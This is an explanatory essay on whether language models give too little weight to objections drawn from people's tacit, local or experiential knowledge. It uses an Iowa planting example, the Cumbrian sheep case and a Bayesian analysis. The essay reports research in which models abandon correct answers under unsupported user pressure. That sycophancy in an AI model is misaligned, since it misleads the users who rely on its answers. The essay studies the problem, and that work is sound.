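# Do AI models undervalue human knowledge that their training did not cover?

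## What it means to undervalue an objection

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that have learned from a vast body of text to write answers, advice and plans. On many matters, the people who consult these models have relevant knowledge that the models lack. When such a person disagrees with an answer, the model may revise it a lot, a little or not at all. The model undervalues the objection if it gives it less weight than the objection's true reliability warrants. Researchers have studied the opposite error, in which a model agrees with its user too readily, much more closely.

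Suppose a farmer in central Iowa asks a model in late April when to plant corn, and the model recommends planting the whole field this week. The farmer objects that the lower half will stay waterlogged. When asked why, he can say only that it always does. He has farmed that field for many years, but he has no moisture readings or drainage survey.

Either choice could hurt his crop. Al-Kaisi (2019) wrote in *Spring Planting and Wet Soil Management*, an article in Iowa State University's crop newsletter, that corn in central Iowa reaches 98% of its potential yield if planted between April 15 and May 9, so a long delay could reduce the farmer's yield. But a heavy tractor compacts wet soil, and tilling compacted soil leaves large, uneven clods, so seeds end up at different depths and seedlings come up irregularly. Al-Kaisi advised farmers to try to wait for the ground to dry while watching the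 calendar, and to judge each field separately. The farmer can do that, but the model can't, because it has never had any data from this field.

The case is invented, but farmers do take advice of this kind from machines. FARMER.CHAT, an advisory service, has handled more than 1.5 million queries in four countries, according to *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026). In February 2026 India launched Bharat-VISTAAR, an AI adviser that farmers can reach by ordinary phone call, according to the country's agricultural research council (ICAR, 2026). In 2025 an Indian pilot sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival by text message to 38.8 million farmers. In follow-up surveys in two states, 31 to 52% of farmers had changed their planting decisions because of the forecasts, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming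 Indian Agriculture* (2026). Farmers could not raise objections with the weather models that produced these forecasts, so the figure shows only that farmers act on such advice.

The claim under examination has four parts:

1. The model and the person disagree about what is true or what to do.
2. The objection carries real information, meaning that the person would be less likely to raise it if the model were right.
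3. The model gives the objection less weight than it warrants.
4. The shortfall is wider for kinds of knowledge that are scarce in the model's training data than for kinds that are plentiful there.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A farmer who complains about wet ground every year, in every field, whatever the weather, disagrees with the model, but the complaint carries no information. There is some evidence that real farmers' judgments are more informative. For *The arable farmer as the assessor of within-field soil variation*, researchers interviewed farmers on four Dutch arable farms, had each one divide a field into patches of uniform soil, and then sampled the patches. The farmers knew a good deal about how their soil varied and used this knowledge intuitively when they tilled, fertilised and sprayed. The organic matter, clay content and fertility of the samples broadly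 matched their maps. The study covered only four farms, and its abstract reports nothing on standing water. But clay content affects drainage (water soaks into coarser soils faster, as Al-Kaisi notes), so the result is some reason to take the farmer's "it always does" more seriously.

How much weight an objection warrants is harder to determine. Its reliability is how often objections like it turn out right, so one dry spring would not show that the model was right to ignore the farmer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, similarly argue that whether an answer should change under challenge depends on the support available at the time, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion can happen to be true. In the farmer's case, though, that support is one short sentence, and the years of experience that make the farmer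 reliable lie outside the conversation. A model could therefore treat the sentence reasonably on its face and still give it less weight than the farmer's record deserves. This is undervaluing too, but the remedy may be for the model to ask a question (how many springs, and after how much rain?) before deciding how much weight to give the objection.

### How a language model comes to know things

Developers first train a model to predict text. The model computes how probable each possible continuation of a passage is. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to make the actual continuation a little more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised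 chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

In post-training, developers may train the model further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards can be based on human preferences between answers or, in subjects such as mathematics and code, on checks by a program. No program can check whether a field in Iowa will drain by May, so how a model handles a farmer's objection probably comes more from human ratings, and from habits it carries over from other subjects, than from any record of which farmers were right.

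A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its weights alone. Its other source is the conversation, which includes what the user writes, documents the user pastes in, and results from a search or another tool. Shapira and colleagues call a revision based on this material "in-context updating", and it is the only way the farmer's experience can reach the model. The state of the lower half is private information, a fact about the case that the person has and the model does not.

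Parametric knowledge follows the training distribution, meaning the text and tasks a model learned from and how often each kind of content appeared. A few subjects fill much of the text, while most pieces of knowledge turn up rarely. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys how training and use lose or distort this rare knowledge. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found that models answered factual questions more accurately when the training text contained more relevant documents, and that the link was causal. Giving the model relevant documents with the question reduced its dependence on what it had seen in training.

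Many guides give planting dates for Iowa corn, but possibly none of them describes the lower half of the farmer's field. Even a soil map can miss it. LandPKS, a project that makes soil-identification tools for people who work the land, warns that the list of soils for a map unit usually names the soils that cover the most area and may omit those that cover little, more often on coarser maps. Much of what people know about their own places, work and bodies has likewise never been written down, or could not be written down fully.

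### Undervaluing and its neighbours

In the farmer's case, a model might undervalue his objection politely. It might thank him for the detail and suggest keeping an eye on low spots, but leave the planting date for the whole field unchanged. The farmer can judge how much weight the model gave his objection from the plan, but not from its courtesy. A model that weighed the objection properly might propose planting the upper half now and checking the lower half before planting it.

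Sycophancy is the opposite error, giving a user's opinion more weight than the evidence for it warrants. In an example from *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly gives Brendan Canty's occupation as musician. The user expresses doubt without giving a reason and asks whether the model is sure, and the model changes its answer to poet.

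General under-updating means changing an answer less than new evidence warrants, whoever supplied the evidence. Suppose the conversation includes a drainage contractor's report on the lower half, with readings that show saturated soil, and the model still recommends planting everything this week. It would be ignoring the contractor as much as the farmer. Shapira and colleagues tested two of Anthropic's models by putting suggested answers to factual questions in the prompt. In half the cases the model had been right and the suggestion was wrong, and in the other half it was the reverse. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the same suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, and Sonnet 5 98%. Opus 5 seems to have been hard to persuade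 in general. These figures don't show how it would treat a person with first-hand knowledge, because the questions came from a multiple-choice exam and the users had no such knowledge.

A model that updates too little on all evidence will undervalue most objections worth hearing. But a model can undervalue some objections without updating too little in general. For example, it could accept a moisture sensor's reading immediately but dismiss an objection from a farmer whose record is just as good. To detect undervaluing as a separate error, an experimenter has to keep the reliability of the information the same and change who or what supplies it.

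Ignorance also differs from undervaluing an objection, because it exists before anyone objects. According to *AgriRegion* (Marshall, Dari and colleagues, 2025), general-purpose models give farm advice that is sound in one region but disastrous in another, where soil, climate or local rules differ. A model that recommends an Ohio sowing date to a grower in Georgia is ignorant. It undervalues an objection only if the grower points out the mistake and the model gives the correction too little weight. Ignorance need not lead to undervaluing, since a model that learned nothing about a field in training could readily defer to someone who farms it, and arguably should.

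Sometimes the person is wrong and the model is right to hold its position. Suppose a contractor laid drainage pipes under the lower half last autumn, and the farmer is judging by earlier springs. He pastes in the results of two hand tests that Al-Kaisi describes. A ribbon of soil pressed out between his thumb and finger broke before it reached five inches, and a ball of soil fell apart when he threw it into the air. Both are signs that the ground is dry enough to till. A model that keeps the planting date is then right to reject his objection. A count of rejected objections therefore cannot measure undervaluing by itself, because it would include both justified and unjustified rejections.

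### Two errors in one model

A model known for giving in to its users can also undervalue them, because it responds to each objection separately. It can give too much weight to a confident but unsupported remark and too little to a hesitant one based on twenty years of experience. Averaging the two errors could even make the model's judgment look good.

Ma and colleagues measured both tendencies in four small open models. When a model answered a question correctly, they had the user suggest a wrong answer without evidence and ask whether it was sure. When it answered wrongly, they gave it a passage of evidence, either as a reference note or as something the user thinks. On a fact-checking set, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 91.2% of its correct answers under this pressure. It corrected 79.9% of its wrong answers when the passage came as a note, but only 56.4% when the same passage came as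 the user's own view. So the model usually gave in to unsupported disagreement, yet was less likely to use good evidence when a user presented it. Some discount may be fair, since "I think" signals less certainty than a reference note does. The discount also didn't appear in every test. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the same model abandoned 43.7% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 15.6% of its wrong ones with the note and 19.3% with the user's version. Those low correction rates may partly reflect the notes, which the researchers had to assemble from Wikipedia pages. These results apply to the farmer only by analogy, because the evidence was written text and he has none to give.

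How much a model yields to an objection can also depend on how the user words it, and the effect of wording differs between models. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had eleven leading models judge 240 short moral stories, added one line of pushback from the user, and compared each new verdict with a control run that left the line out. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another. Anthropic's haiku-4.5 yielded more to the dispute (21.7 points) than to the opinion (13.1 points). Across ten of the models, how far a model yielded to stated opinions was almost unrelated to how far it yielded to disputes. Huang and Zhang measured only whether verdicts moved and did not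 treat the stories' consensus labels as the truth, so the results do not show whether a model yielded too much or too little.

Most published measurements would miss this. Studies that challenge a model's answers mostly count the correct answers it abandons, as *Room to Reconsider* (2026) observes, and leave out the wrong answers it corrects. Some newer work, such as *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), scores sycophancy and correction separately. That paper also records how often a model keeps an answer that was wrong to begin with. This is the closest measure of the farmer's complaint, but it includes cases where the user gave the model no good reason to change.

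Another of Huang and Zhang's results counts against the fourth part of the claim. Models changed their answers far more on stories where their own repeated answers were divided than on stories where they always answered alike, and the difference was about 40 points when an opinion was stated. If scarce training data makes a model's answers inconsistent, it should also make the model easier to sway, and people whose knowledge is rarely written down would get more weight than others, perhaps too much. The farmer's case is different because the model's answer rests on a rule that its training covered well. The model can be confident about corn in central Iowa while having no information about the lower half of this field. If the claim holds anywhere, it is most likely to hold in cases like this one, where the general rule is well documented and the exception is not.

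## Tacit, local and experiential knowledge

The Iowa farmer cannot fully explain how he recognises ground that will stay wet. His knowledge is about one field, and he learned it by farming that field for years. Such knowledge is tacit, local and experiential, and philosophers, economists and sociologists studied each of these features long before language models existed. The features often occur together, but each keeps knowledge out of text for a different reason, so a model would need to respond to each differently.

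### Three kinds of knowledge

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing facts about it. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player can recite them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the first wouldn't help, since he would have to know how to apply that one too, and so on. At some point a player has to be able to apply a rule without consulting another.

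This claim is about using knowledge, and it does not imply that skill is beyond description. Ryle thought it was always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. The claim also does not show that a machine trained on text must lack skill. For Ryle, people show know-how in what they do, so a model that reliably gave good advice about wet fields could fairly be said to have it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, his argument also does not count against the view that internal states of grasping truths distinguish intelligent from unintelligent action.

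In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) held that there are "things that we know but cannot tell". He could ride a bicycle, but he couldn't say how he kept his balance. Polanyi argued that people can describe what they attend to directly, but are unsure or ignorant of the things they rely on while attending to something else. A farmer looking over a field is attending to whether it is ready. The colour of the soil and its give under his boots may shape his judgment without his noticing them. If someone asks him for his reasons, his list may be short or wrong even when his judgment is good.

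The farmer's objection is a hard case for the idea of tacit knowledge because he has put it into words. His claim that "the lower half will stay waterlogged" is explicit, and only his grounds for it are tacit. The same is true of every objection based on tacit knowledge, since an objection has to be stated before anyone can weigh it.

Local knowledge need not be tacit. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an essay against central economic planning, Friedrich Hayek (1945) called it knowledge "of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who earns a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail empty or half empty. The shipper could state what he knows in one sentence. But such facts lose detail when a central authority collects them as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be crucial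 to a specific decision. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". He added that this man knows too little about the wider economy to decide well alone, and that prices supply much of the information he lacks.

Whether knowledge is local in Hayek's sense depends on who has it. A tide table concerns one harbour on one day, but anyone can look it up, so it gives people at the harbour no advantage. Hayek's traders profit from circumstances that other people don't know about. Local knowledge can also become public, as part of the farmer's would if a moisture sensor in the lower half of his field published its readings online.

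In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used the Greek word mētis for practical skill that is rooted in local conditions, and argued that large state schemes often failed because planners had dismissed it. One of his examples is the advice that Native Americans are said to have given European settlers, to plant corn when the oak leaves are the size of a squirrel's ear. Unlike a calendar date, this rule adjusts to each spring. It is now in print, so a model can recite it, but only someone who can see an oak can apply it.

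Experiential knowledge comes from living through something, such as a job or an illness. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote address to software engineers, Mary Shaw (2026) recalled visiting a chemical plant that had just built a central control room. The company found that the room gave it less control than expected. Experienced operators had been catching problems early by noticing a new smell, a change in a sound or a whiff of oil as they walked through the plant, and they could notice none of these from the control room. Their skill was intact, but it depended on direct contact with the plant, and a model that receives only typed text has never had that kind of contact.

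It is harder to judge the value of what patients know from experience. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002), in *Third Wave of Science Studies*, discuss activists from San Francisco's gay community who wanted a say in how researchers tested AIDS treatments. The activists had relevant experience from the start, but they gained a place in the scientific discussion only after they learned the language of the science. By then, some of their knowledge came from study, so it is hard to say whether experience or study made their contributions valuable.

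### Sheep farmers and scientists in Cumbria

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the uplands of Britain. For *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the sociologist Brian Wynne (1992) interviewed sheep farmers in the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, about what followed. Scientists and politicians at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 13 May, the agriculture ministry found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian hills, above the limit of 1,000 (Nisbet, 2026, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*). A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. On 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas and said the ban would last three weeks.

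The forecast was reasonable if its main assumption held. The concentration of caesium in a lamb's body halves about every 12 days, so a lamb at 1,500 becquerels falls below the limit in about a week and reaches roughly 450 after three weeks, provided it takes in no more. The scientists assumed that the soil would bind the caesium and keep it out of new grass, as researchers had observed in lowland clay soils. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating it. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. It covered fewer farms over the years, but the last restrictions ended only in June 2012, 26 years after the accident.

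Meanwhile, the scientists advised farmers to hold on to their lambs until the contamination fell. Hill farmers sell their lambs in late summer and autumn, before the scarce valley grass runs out. Officials suggested keeping the lambs on this grass longer, because it was cleaner than the grass on the hilltops. One farmer told Wynne that the valley would "be reduced to a desert in days", and the damage would have carried over into the next year's breeding. Some farmers waited as advised, but the levels did not drop and they missed the period for claiming compensation. Another farmer, recalling an official who had mentioned straw as a feed, said he had never heard of a sheep that would eat it.

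In the clearest episode, scientists wanted to test whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on the ground would reduce contamination. They fenced sheep into plots with different amounts of the mineral to compare them. The farmers objected that these sheep were used to roaming open hills and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given. The farmers had made their prediction from years of experience with these animals, without any data on fenced hill sheep.

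Their case was weaker on where the caesium came from. Many suspected Sellafield, a nuclear complex on the nearby coast that includes the Windscale site, where a reactor caught fire in 1957. They pointed out that the worst contamination lay close to the plant, and that the authorities had kept much about the fire secret. When they asked for hilltop measurements from before 1986, the ministry could produce none. Government scientists replied that the fallout had Chernobyl's "fingerprint". Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 rises with age. It was about two to one in material from Chernobyl and about ten to one in typical material from Sellafield.

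The scientists presented this as settled, but later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from nuclear weapons tests, the 1957 fire and other sources. So the farmers were right to doubt the official account. Many of them believed that Sellafield was the main source, which the admission does not show.

Wynne does not credit the farmers with foreseeing how caesium would behave in peat. Some ecologists later told him that they had known and had warned the government, but that its advisers, who thought mainly in terms of physics, had ignored them. If so, other scientists could have corrected the most damaging mistake. Wynne also gathered his examples from interviews after the event and did not count how often the farmers' objections proved right or wrong. The study therefore shows that experts can do great harm by dismissing sound local objections, but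 not how reliable a typical objection from these farmers was.

Nisbet describes how farmers helped monitoring teams measure their sheep and over time came to trust researchers from a nearby institute, who were open about what they didn't know. But a general method of estimating risk did most to end the restrictions. In new surveys in 2010 and 2011, the estimated average radiation dose to people who ate a lot of this lamb was less than a tenth of the usual reference level, and the Food Standards Agency concluded that the controls were out of proportion to the risk. Farmers took part in the consultation before the decision, but knowledge of sheep and hills could not have settled whether the risk justified the controls.

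This is only an analogy to language models, since the scientists were people working for institutions with reputations to defend. Still, they made the same kind of error as in the Iowa case. They were confident because a general rule had good support, but most of that support came from places unlike the one they were advising on.

### Which experience counts

Collins and Evans think the Cumbrian sheep farmers were a small group of specialists without certificates rather than lay people, so the case does not show that scientists should listen to the public more. In their view, the farmers' knowledge of hill sheep was as specialised as any scientist's knowledge of radiation. To separate this expertise from the farmers' rights as owners, Collins and Evans imagine that London financiers bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have gained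 an owner's say in what happened to the sheep, but the farmers would still have had the expertise.

Experience alone is not enough for expertise, however. Someone who has spent many mornings lying in bed is not an expert at it, because anyone can do it equally well without practice. Astrologers do master a difficult skill through long experience, but Collins and Evans would not let them contribute to technical decisions, because astrology has no continuity with the relevant sciences. Collins and Evans admit that they have little to offer on how to judge this continuity, beyond what scientifically minded societies accept at a given time. This weakens their criterion as a rule for weighing objections, since knowledge that is new to science may look discontinuous with it at first.

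Two staged crashes in 1984 show how first-hand observation can mislead. In England, the electricity board drove a train at high speed into a flask of the kind it used to transport spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman presented this as proof of safety. In California, government agencies crashed a remotely controlled airliner carrying a fuel additive meant to reduce fires. Flames destroyed most of the aircraft, and newspapers declared the additive a failure. Specialists disputed both conclusions. The organisers of the train test had removed the wagon's wheels and the rails beyond the point of impact, either of which could have made the crash worse for the flask. The aircraft had hit harder than planned, a steel pylon had entered an engine, and some passengers could have escaped the fire. Television viewers had seen both events themselves but lacked the experience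 to know what to look for.

For the Iowa farmer, this suggests asking what his experience has trained him to judge. After many springs of watching water drain from the lower half, he is well prepared to predict whether it will drain this spring, but poorly prepared to judge whether a new seed coating works, even if he has used it for a year.

Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to add to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold a useful conversation with the people in it. They suggest that two groups can combine their knowledge even if only one has interactional expertise in the other's field, and that this group is then responsible for combining it. In Cumbria the farmers did not speak the language of radiation science, so the scientists needed to learn from them. A language model can usually discuss soil physics and follow a farmer's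 way of talking about his land. If that amounts to interactional expertise, the model should work out how his remark bears on its plan instead of waiting for him to restate it in technical terms.

### Five ways that knowledge can lie outside training

Knowledge can be missing from a model's training because nobody wrote it down, because few people did, or because they wrote it in a little-read language, in an informal place, or after training ended. It can also be missing because it concerns only the case at hand. A model could respond differently to each kind of gap.

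Cumbrian farmers learned to manage hill sheep through talk and apprenticeship, and Wynne found that nobody had codified what they knew. Shaw argues that such knowledge leaves few traces in digital records, so AI models represent it weakly. She reports that Ford tried to replace people with AI, lost critical knowledge, and is now trying to rehire senior engineers who have it. A model can't find unwritten knowledge by searching, but it could ask someone who has it for examples of past decisions instead of reasons, since people often remember what they did better than they can explain why. It could also treat an unexplained judgment as evidence when the person has a good record in similar cases.

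Kandpal and colleagues found that models poorly learn knowledge that appears in only a few documents. A model with a search tool can look for those documents, but recognising that it needs to search may be harder, because it can answer fluently from a widely documented rule with no sign that an exception exists.

A hill farmer's diary in Welsh, a drainage board's minutes or a thread in a private chat group might contain the information a model needs. This knowledge is already in words, and the obstacle is language or access. A model can translate a text or search in another language, but it can't read a private conversation without permission. Shaw gives the example of Unblocked, a software tool designed to reconstruct the reasons behind a program from a team's notes and conversations. It works only if it has access to those discussions. In such cases a model could ask whether the person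 has messages or notes to share.

A search or a pasted document can supply text newer than a model's training, though the model may still keep to its older answer. People make a similar mistake with old records. An interviewee in *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic* said that officials in north Cumbria searched by helicopter for half a million sheep that did not exist. It was May, in the middle of lambing, and the officials were relying on a June count from two years earlier, when there would have been many more animals on the farms. The interviewee said local people tried to explain this, but the officials wouldn't accept it. A model could at least compare the date and season of its information with the situation a user describes.

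Private information, such as the state of the lower half of the farmer's field this week, may be easy to express, but no public source contains it. Hayek's shipper has the same kind of advantage when he knows that a certain vessel will leave half empty. A model can ask for the fact, request a simple test or a photograph, or make its plan depend on the answer. Researchers can directly measure whether professionals' private information improves on a model's predictions.

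Most objections involve more than one of these gaps. The farmers' warning about fences, for example, relied on unwritten skill and concerned particular flocks on particular hills. A person's word matters most when the knowledge is unwritten or private to the case, because that person may be the only source, and a model that gives the objection too little weight then has no other way to find its mistake. If the knowledge is rare, informally recorded or recent, the model can often check the objection against a document.

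### What a language model learned from expert tutors

A strict reading of Polanyi would imply that models can learn tacit knowledge only to the extent that experts manage to explain it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, challenged this by asking whether a model could work out what experts know from what they do. They used real online tutoring conversations in which a primary-school pupil makes a mistake in mathematics. Each came with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. Earlier researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step guide.

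Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking as a series of steps. For comparison, they had it write one guide without seeing any conversations, and another from the conversations but limited to three steps, like the experts' own. They then tested the guides on people with no experience of tutoring mathematics. After exclusions, 456 participants each replied to five pupils' mistakes. Most had studied one of the guides, while a control group had studied none. GPT-4o rated the replies for usefulness and caring on scales from 0 to 10.

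| Guidance that novices received | Average gap to experts' replies (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Model's guide, written without conversations | 0.48 |
| Model's guide from conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Guide based on interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Model's guide from conversations, no limit on steps | −0.09 |

With the unrestricted guide drawn from the conversations, novices scored about the same as the experts. The gap was 0.52 points smaller than with the guide based on the experts' own explanations, a statistically significant difference. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, they were rated 0.25 points higher with the conversation-based guide than with the interview-based one. This second result also held when Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the whole task. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, failed at the task, and its replies were worse with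 its own guides than with the experts'. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o, so better results than the study's may now be possible.

Compared with novices who used the interview-based guide, however, those who used the model's guide wrote replies that were significantly more caring but not significantly more useful. The guide's instructions included acknowledging the pupil's effort first, and about 60% of the replies opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try". This is good teaching practice, but it is widely known. The guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations also recommended an encouraging tone, though less prominently. And when GPT-4o wrote replies using general tutoring tips from two university web pages, it scored about as well overall as with the guide from the conversations. But its replies scored higher on usefulness with that guide than with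 either set of tips, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, which is better evidence that the model had learned something specific.

The ratings are another limitation. Eight experienced tutors scored a sample of replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). Nobody measured whether pupils learned more.

Even so, the results count against the claim that models can't learn tacit knowledge at all. A model may be able to learn part of a skill that an expert can't explain, if enough of the expert's decisions are on record. Results from one to three conversations were unstable and no better than the experts' replies, while larger samples gave consistently better results. So if the Iowa farmer has kept a record of when he planted each half of the field and how the crop came up, a model could look for the pattern behind "it always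 does".

The farmer would still need to confirm such a pattern. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, point out that many different accounts of an expert's method can fit the same observations. The farmer may have planted the lower half late in some years because it was wet, and in others because his tractor had broken down. Learning from observations also depends on having records of similar situations. The tutors' conversations contained hundreds of pupils' mistakes, each with an expert's reply. The scientists could have learned what would happen in the bentonite trial by asking the Cumbrian farmers. A complete record of the farmers' decisions might not have shown this, because they had let their sheep roam open hills for generations and may never have fenced a flock.

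## How much weight an objection should get

The Cumbrian farmers were right about the bentonite trial, but nobody counted how often their warnings were wrong. That count matters because how far an objection should shift a model's confidence depends on how often the person objects to good plans as well as bad ones. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the calculation.

### The updating rule

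The rule is simplest in odds. If there is one chance in five that a plan is bad, the odds that it is bad are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio of an objection is how many times more probable the objection is if the model is wrong than if it is right. The rule is:

*prior odds that the model is wrong × likelihood ratio of the objection = posterior odds that the model is wrong*

Prior odds are the odds before the objection, and posterior odds are the odds after it.

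Suppose the model's plan is for the Iowa farmer to plant his whole field this week. In this invented example, the plan has a 0.8 probability of being good, which would make it worth 10 units more to him than leaving the field unplanted for now, and a 0.2 probability of being bad, which would make it worth 30 units less. On average, planting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 units more than waiting, so without further information the model should recommend planting.

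Then the farmer objects. Suppose he objects to 90% of bad plans and 20% of good ones. The likelihood ratio is 90/20, or 4.5, so the odds that the plan is bad rise from 0.25 to 1.125, a probability of about 0.53. Acting is now worth about −11, so the model should withdraw the plan. But if the model wrongly assumes that he objects to half of all plans, whether good or bad, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 0.25. The model still values the plan at 2, so it goes ahead.

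After the objection, there is still a 47% chance that the plan is good. If digging a few holes in the lower half would settle the matter, the farmer could plant if the ground was fit and wait otherwise. That is worth 4.7 on average, while dropping the plan is worth 0, so an easy check is better than either insisting on the plan or withdrawing it.

The weight of an objection depends on the ratio of the two rates, not on how often the person objects. A quiet farmer who objects to 9% of bad plans and 2% of good ones also has a ratio of 4.5, so his objection deserves the same weight. But his silence is much weaker evidence that a plan is good. If the first farmer raises no objection, the chance that the plan is bad falls from 20% to 3%, whereas it falls only to 19% if the quiet farmer raises none.

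The model's starting confidence matters too. If the model had initially thought the plan had only a 2% chance of being bad, the same objection would raise that chance to about 8%. Acting would still be worth 6.6, so the model would be right to keep the plan. With these payoffs, the farmer's objection should stop the plan only if the model initially thought the plan had more than about a 7% chance of being bad.

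A second objection multiplies the odds again only if it is independent of the first. If a neighbour with the same record checks the field himself and also objects, the chance that the plan is bad rises to about 84%. His objection adds nothing if he is repeating what the farmer told him. The farmer repeating himself more forcefully also adds nothing, unless he does so more often when he is right.

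### An exact definition of undervaluing

A model undervalues an objection when the likelihood ratio it acts on is lower than the true one. The true ratio is how often people like the objector raise similar objections to bad plans, divided by how often they raise them to good plans. It can differ between subjects for the same person. Collins and Evans's reasoning implies that the farmer's ratio should be higher on drainage than on seed coatings. The model may not be able to report the ratio it acts on, but an observer can work it out from how far the model's confidence moves. If the model's estimate of the chance that the plan is bad rises from 20% to 27% after the objection, it treated the objection as having a ratio of about 1.5.

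This definition separates undervaluing from overconfidence. A model that wrongly starts with 99% confidence in its plan can apply the correct ratio of 4.5 and still reject a sound objection. That model misjudges its own reliability, whereas a model that undervalues the objection misjudges the farmer's. According to the fourth part of the claim, which concerns only the farmer's reliability, the ratio models act on falls further below the true one when the person's knowledge is scarce in training data.

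Whether a model changes its plan is a poor measure of whether it undervalues an objection. In the example, any ratio above about 1.33 makes planting a losing choice. A model that uses a ratio of 1.5 correctly withdraws the plan, even though it gives the objection far too little weight. A model that uses 1.2 goes ahead with planting. An experiment that recorded only the final decisions would miss the first model's error.

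The rule does not require the objector to give reasons. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two people who can simply "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime. Both are extremely accurate but occasionally make mistakes. If they disagree about a number, each should become less confident, even though neither can offer an argument. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, compares a person's judgment to litmus paper. Chemists take red litmus paper as a sign of acid because the two reliably go together, and people can trust a weather forecaster for the same sort of reason.

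Reasons are still useful because the model can check them, and because sound objections may be more likely to come with good ones. But a poor explanation may be only weak evidence against an objection. Suppose the farmer can't explain 80% of his sound objections or 90% of his mistaken ones. Then his failure to explain this one lowers the ratio only from 4.5 to 4. If Polanyi was right that skilled people often can't say what they rely on, a model that dismisses every unexplained objection will discard a lot of good evidence.

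### Disagreement between equals

The rule doesn't supply the prior odds or the ratio. Philosophers have debated a closely related problem, whether someone who disagrees with an equally capable person may conclude from their own reasoning on the disputed question that the other person is probably wrong.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that they may not. He imagines two friends who watch the same horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. His argument runs as follows:

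1. Before a race, one of the friends thinks that if they disagree, each is equally likely to be mistaken. This is what Elga means by treating someone as a peer.
2. Suppose that, when they do disagree, this friend may reasonably be 70% confident of being right.
3. After many disagreements, and without learning any official results, this friend could then become almost certain of being the better judge.
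4. That is absurd, because comparing two sets of answers doesn't show who made more of the mistakes.
5. So this friend should be only 50% confident of being right.

Elga calls this the equal weight view, but it also applies to people who are not equals. After a disagreement, a person's confidence in being right should match how often they would have expected to be right in such a disagreement, setting aside their reasoning about the question. The circumstances also count, so if one friend can't think straight in hot weather and the day was hot, the other may favour their own answer.

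By this standard, the farmer and the model are almost exactly peers. Of 100 plans like this one, 80 are good and 20 are bad. The farmer objects to 16 of the good ones and 18 of the bad ones, so he is right in 18 of their 34 disagreements. A model that used only its 80% success rate might predict that it would be right in most of these disagreements, but it would be right in fewer than half.

Elga's argument also implies that the model should not estimate the farmer's reliability by checking his past objections against its own plans. It thought all of those plans were good, so it would count all 34 objections as false alarms. Only the harvests, or some other independent evidence, could show that 18 of them were sound.

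Christensen reaches a similar conclusion using the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic each work out an equal share of the bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen holds that each should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. He argues that people should judge who probably made the mistake on grounds independent of their reasoning about the disputed question. The friend who got $43 could cite the other's tiredness, but couldn't argue that she must be wrong because the answer is $43.

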